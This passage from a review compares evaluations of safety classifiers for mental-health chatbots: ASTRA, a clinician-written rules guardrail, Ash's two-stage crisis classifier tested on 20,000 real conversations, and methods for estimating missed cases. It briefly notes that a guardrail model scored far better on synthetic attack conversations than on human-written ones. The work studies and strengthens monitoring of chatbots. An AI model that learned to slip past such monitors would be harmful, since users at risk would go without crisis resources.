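The psychologists did not think the system made the chatbots colder, and Qwen3.5-27B's replies became slightly warmer. The size of the gain is uncertain, with an interval of 7 to 50 percentage points for GPT-5-chat. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain required a classifier, since the instructions alone might have helped. To find out, the researchers could have given the chatbot the same instructions at the start of every conversation.

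### Conversations and rules written by clinicians

*Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke) describes ASTRA, a separate safety module from Rush University Medical Center in Chicago. Three clinicians wrote 100 conversations between users and an AI therapist, with about half of the risks stated openly and half only hinted at. ASTRA, which is GPT-5-chat with a prompt, checked each finished conversation for eight problems, four concerning the user and four concerning the AI therapist.

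ASTRA flagged all 21 conversations in which the user showed signs of self-harm and raised no false alarms in the other 79. With only 21 cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 84%. Its sensitivity was lower, at 74%, for detecting when the therapist had responded badly to such signs.

The people who labelled the conversations used the same written definitions as ASTRA, which makes agreement easier. The clinicians also wrote each conversation to contain particular problems, which real users don't do. Szoke warns that the results don't show that ASTRA is ready for deployment. ASTRA gives one verdict on a finished conversation, so the results also can't show whether it would have flagged a problem in time.

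Clinicians can also write the rules that a guardrail applies. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model answers questions about a user's message and a chatbot's reply, such as whether the message signals a crisis. The system then applies fixed rules to the answers to determine whether the reply is acceptable. Two trainee clinical psychologists settled the rules, one of which requires the reply to include a crisis resource in certain cases.

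The system required a crisis resource for 39 of the 81 messages that didn't need one. The same language model made this mistake for only 23 when it judged the exchanges directly. Each approach missed 2 of the 13 cases where the clinicians saw a violation.

When an answer is unclear, the system assumes the more dangerous possibility. On 500 borderline health questions, it left only 56 replies unchanged. This caution would do little to catch risk that builds over a conversation, because a message judged alone can get a clear answer. A request for a vegetarian main course gets "no crisis", whatever the user wrote earlier. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and tested only single exchanges.

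### 20,000 conversations with Ash

*Beyond Simulations* is the largest of these tests and the only one that uses real conversations. It first appeared in January 2026 and has since been revised. Four of its six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health app Ash.

Ash's classifier works in two stages. A fast model compares the meaning of each message with examples of risk and flags anything that might be relevant. A slower language model then checks the flag. If it confirms suicide risk, the app shows a crisis banner and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns. Even if the classifier misses a risk, the chatbot can recognise it and recommend a crisis line.

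The researchers sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A separate language model, the judge, checked each conversation four times for suicidal ideation or self-harm. Clinicians then read the conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not. The December cut-off was stricter because the September one had left the clinicians with too many conversations to read.

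| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Checks in which the judge had to see risk | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Those the classifier had also flagged | 300 | 156 |
| Those the clinicians read | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed, so the classifier had missed it | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources from the chatbot either | 3 | 0 |

The study counts a failure only if neither the banner nor the chatbot gave the user crisis resources. There were 3 such failures in the 800 conversations the judge flagged (0.38%), all involving self-harm without suicidal intent. This is a sensible measure of the whole product, although the 800 include 264 conversations in which the clinicians found no risk. It greatly overstates the classifier's own performance, because the classifier missed 80 conversations and the chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of them.

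The study doesn't report the classifier's sensitivity, but its figures allow a rough estimate. No clinician checked the 456 conversations that both the judge and the classifier flagged, but if all of them were truly risky, the classifier found 456 of 536 risky conversations, or 85%.

The other estimate uses a random sample of 600 of the 20,000 conversations. Clinicians read them without knowing how the judge or the classifier had labelled them, and found risk in six, or 1%. That suggests about 200 risky conversations in total. The classifier missed at least 80 of these, so it detected at most 120, a sensitivity of 60%. Six cases are too few for a precise figure. The true share of risky conversations could plausibly be as high as 2.2%, which would allow a sensitivity of up to about 82%.

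At least one miss was a multi-turn problem. A user had explained early in the conversation what certain expressions meant to them, and the classifier didn't recognise the risk when only those expressions appeared later. The chatbot had the explanation in its context and provided crisis resources.

The researchers also ran Ash's chatbot through four published sets of simulated tests. In two of them, Ash and the general-purpose models all scored close to 100%, so these tests could no longer show which was better. In another, which used requests about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, Ash gave a harmful reply 6.2% of the time, compared with 17% to 52% for the other models.

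These results can't show whether simulated tests predict performance in real use. The simulated tests used the chatbot without its classifier or banner, and mostly measured whether it gave out harmful information. The evaluation on real conversations covered the whole product and measured whether users at risk received crisis resources. A direct comparison would require running the same classifier on both kinds of conversation and scoring it against the same labels.

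### Estimating how many cases a classifier missed

Clinicians can't read every conversation that a classifier left unflagged, but they can read a random sample. If they find no failures in *n* conversations, the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 3/*n*, by the "rule of three". At that rate, the chance of finding no failures would be only about 5%, and at higher rates it would be even smaller. In the random sample of 600 Ash conversations, every user at risk had received crisis resources, so the upper limit is 3/600, or 0.5%.

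The failure rate is a share of all conversations, only about 1% of which contained any risk. A rate of 0.5% would therefore mean that about half of the users at risk received no crisis resources. The direct calculation gives nearly the same answer, since six successes in six cases are compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%.

The judge helps by directing clinicians to the conversations most likely to contain missed cases. It also found all six risky conversations in the random sample, but with only six cases, its true sensitivity could still be 54%. Because the judge and the classifier's second stage are both language models, they may miss the same indirect signs.

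An invented example shows how much the unread conversations matter. A classifier flags 200 of 20,000 conversations, and reviewers confirm that 120 are risky. A judge picks out 300 of the others, and reviewers confirm 80. The reviewers then read a random 600 of the remaining 19,500, so each risky conversation they find there represents an estimated 32.5 risky conversations in that group.

| Risky conversations among the 600 | Estimated number among the 19,500 | Estimated sensitivity of the classifier |
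|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 33 | 52% |
| 2 | 65 | 45% |

Even if the reviewers find no further missed cases, the rule of three allows for up to 98, which would lower the sensitivity to 40%. If they read 3,000 conversations and found none, the lowest plausible sensitivity would be 55%. Without the last step, they would report 60% with no estimate of how wrong it might be.

Reviewers can learn more from the same effort by reading more of the conversations that came close to a flag, as long as they weight each one correctly in the estimate. The September batch allowed a partial version of this. In 318 conversations, the judge detected risk in only one or two of its four checks, and none of these was a case where the user needed crisis resources but got none.

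Sampling can't reveal risk that the text doesn't show, or risk among people outside the sampled group, such as Ash users who chose not to share their data.

### What each kind of data can support

The table compares the MindGuard test set, Sword Health's simulated conversations and the Ash conversations.

| | Role-played | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the user's messages | Psychologists | A language model | Users |
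| Conversations with risk | 25% | 75% | About 1% |
| Length | About 17 user messages | About 14 turns, always under 50 | Whatever the user chose, from 3 messages up |
| Privacy | No patient data, so the company could publish them | No patient data, so the company could publish them | Sensitive, so the transcripts stay private |
| Onset of risk | Annotators mark it | Designers can plan it, but annotators have to check it | Unknown unless annotators mark it |

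**Role-played conversations** have the advantage of being written by people. But the psychologists playing patients know which signs other psychologists look for, and may express them more clearly than patients would. With enough of these conversations, they are good for comparing classifiers on the same material. Getting 170 risky conversations instead of 17, at the same proportion of risky to other conversations, would take psychologists about 280 hours of chatting, plus the time needed to label the messages.

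**Simulated conversations** are cheap to produce, and their designers can vary one thing at a time, such as when a sign of risk appears. This makes them useful for testing why a classifier fails, or whether a new version is worse than the last. However, clinicians who read the finished conversation may see more or less risk than the designers intended, so the plan for a simulated user is not a reliable label.

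High scores on simulated conversations may also not carry over to conversations written by people. In Mishra and colleagues' study of attacks on chatbots, Llama Guard 3 1B reached an area under the curve of nearly 1 on synthetic conversations but only 0.695 on human-written ones.

**Real conversations** are the only sound basis for estimating how often a classifier raises a flag in a particular service, how many of those flags are correct and how much work they create for reviewers. They also contain language that nobody thought to simulate. They are much weaker evidence about sensitivity because risk is rare. If the transcripts are private, outsiders can't check the labels. The Ash study also can't show how early the flags came, because the clinicians labelled whole conversations and didn't mark when the risk began.

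Independent tests of guardrail classifiers are rare, whether on role-played, simulated or real conversations. One exception is a test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (2026), researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai found that its crisis alerts appeared inconsistently, even when users described specific plans for self-harm.

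All three sets of conversations also come from mental health support, where people expect to talk about their feelings. None resembles the birthday-dinner conversation, where the warning signs are scattered among requests for recipes and a shopping list. A classifier could do well on all three sets and still not detect the risk in that conversation until message 11.
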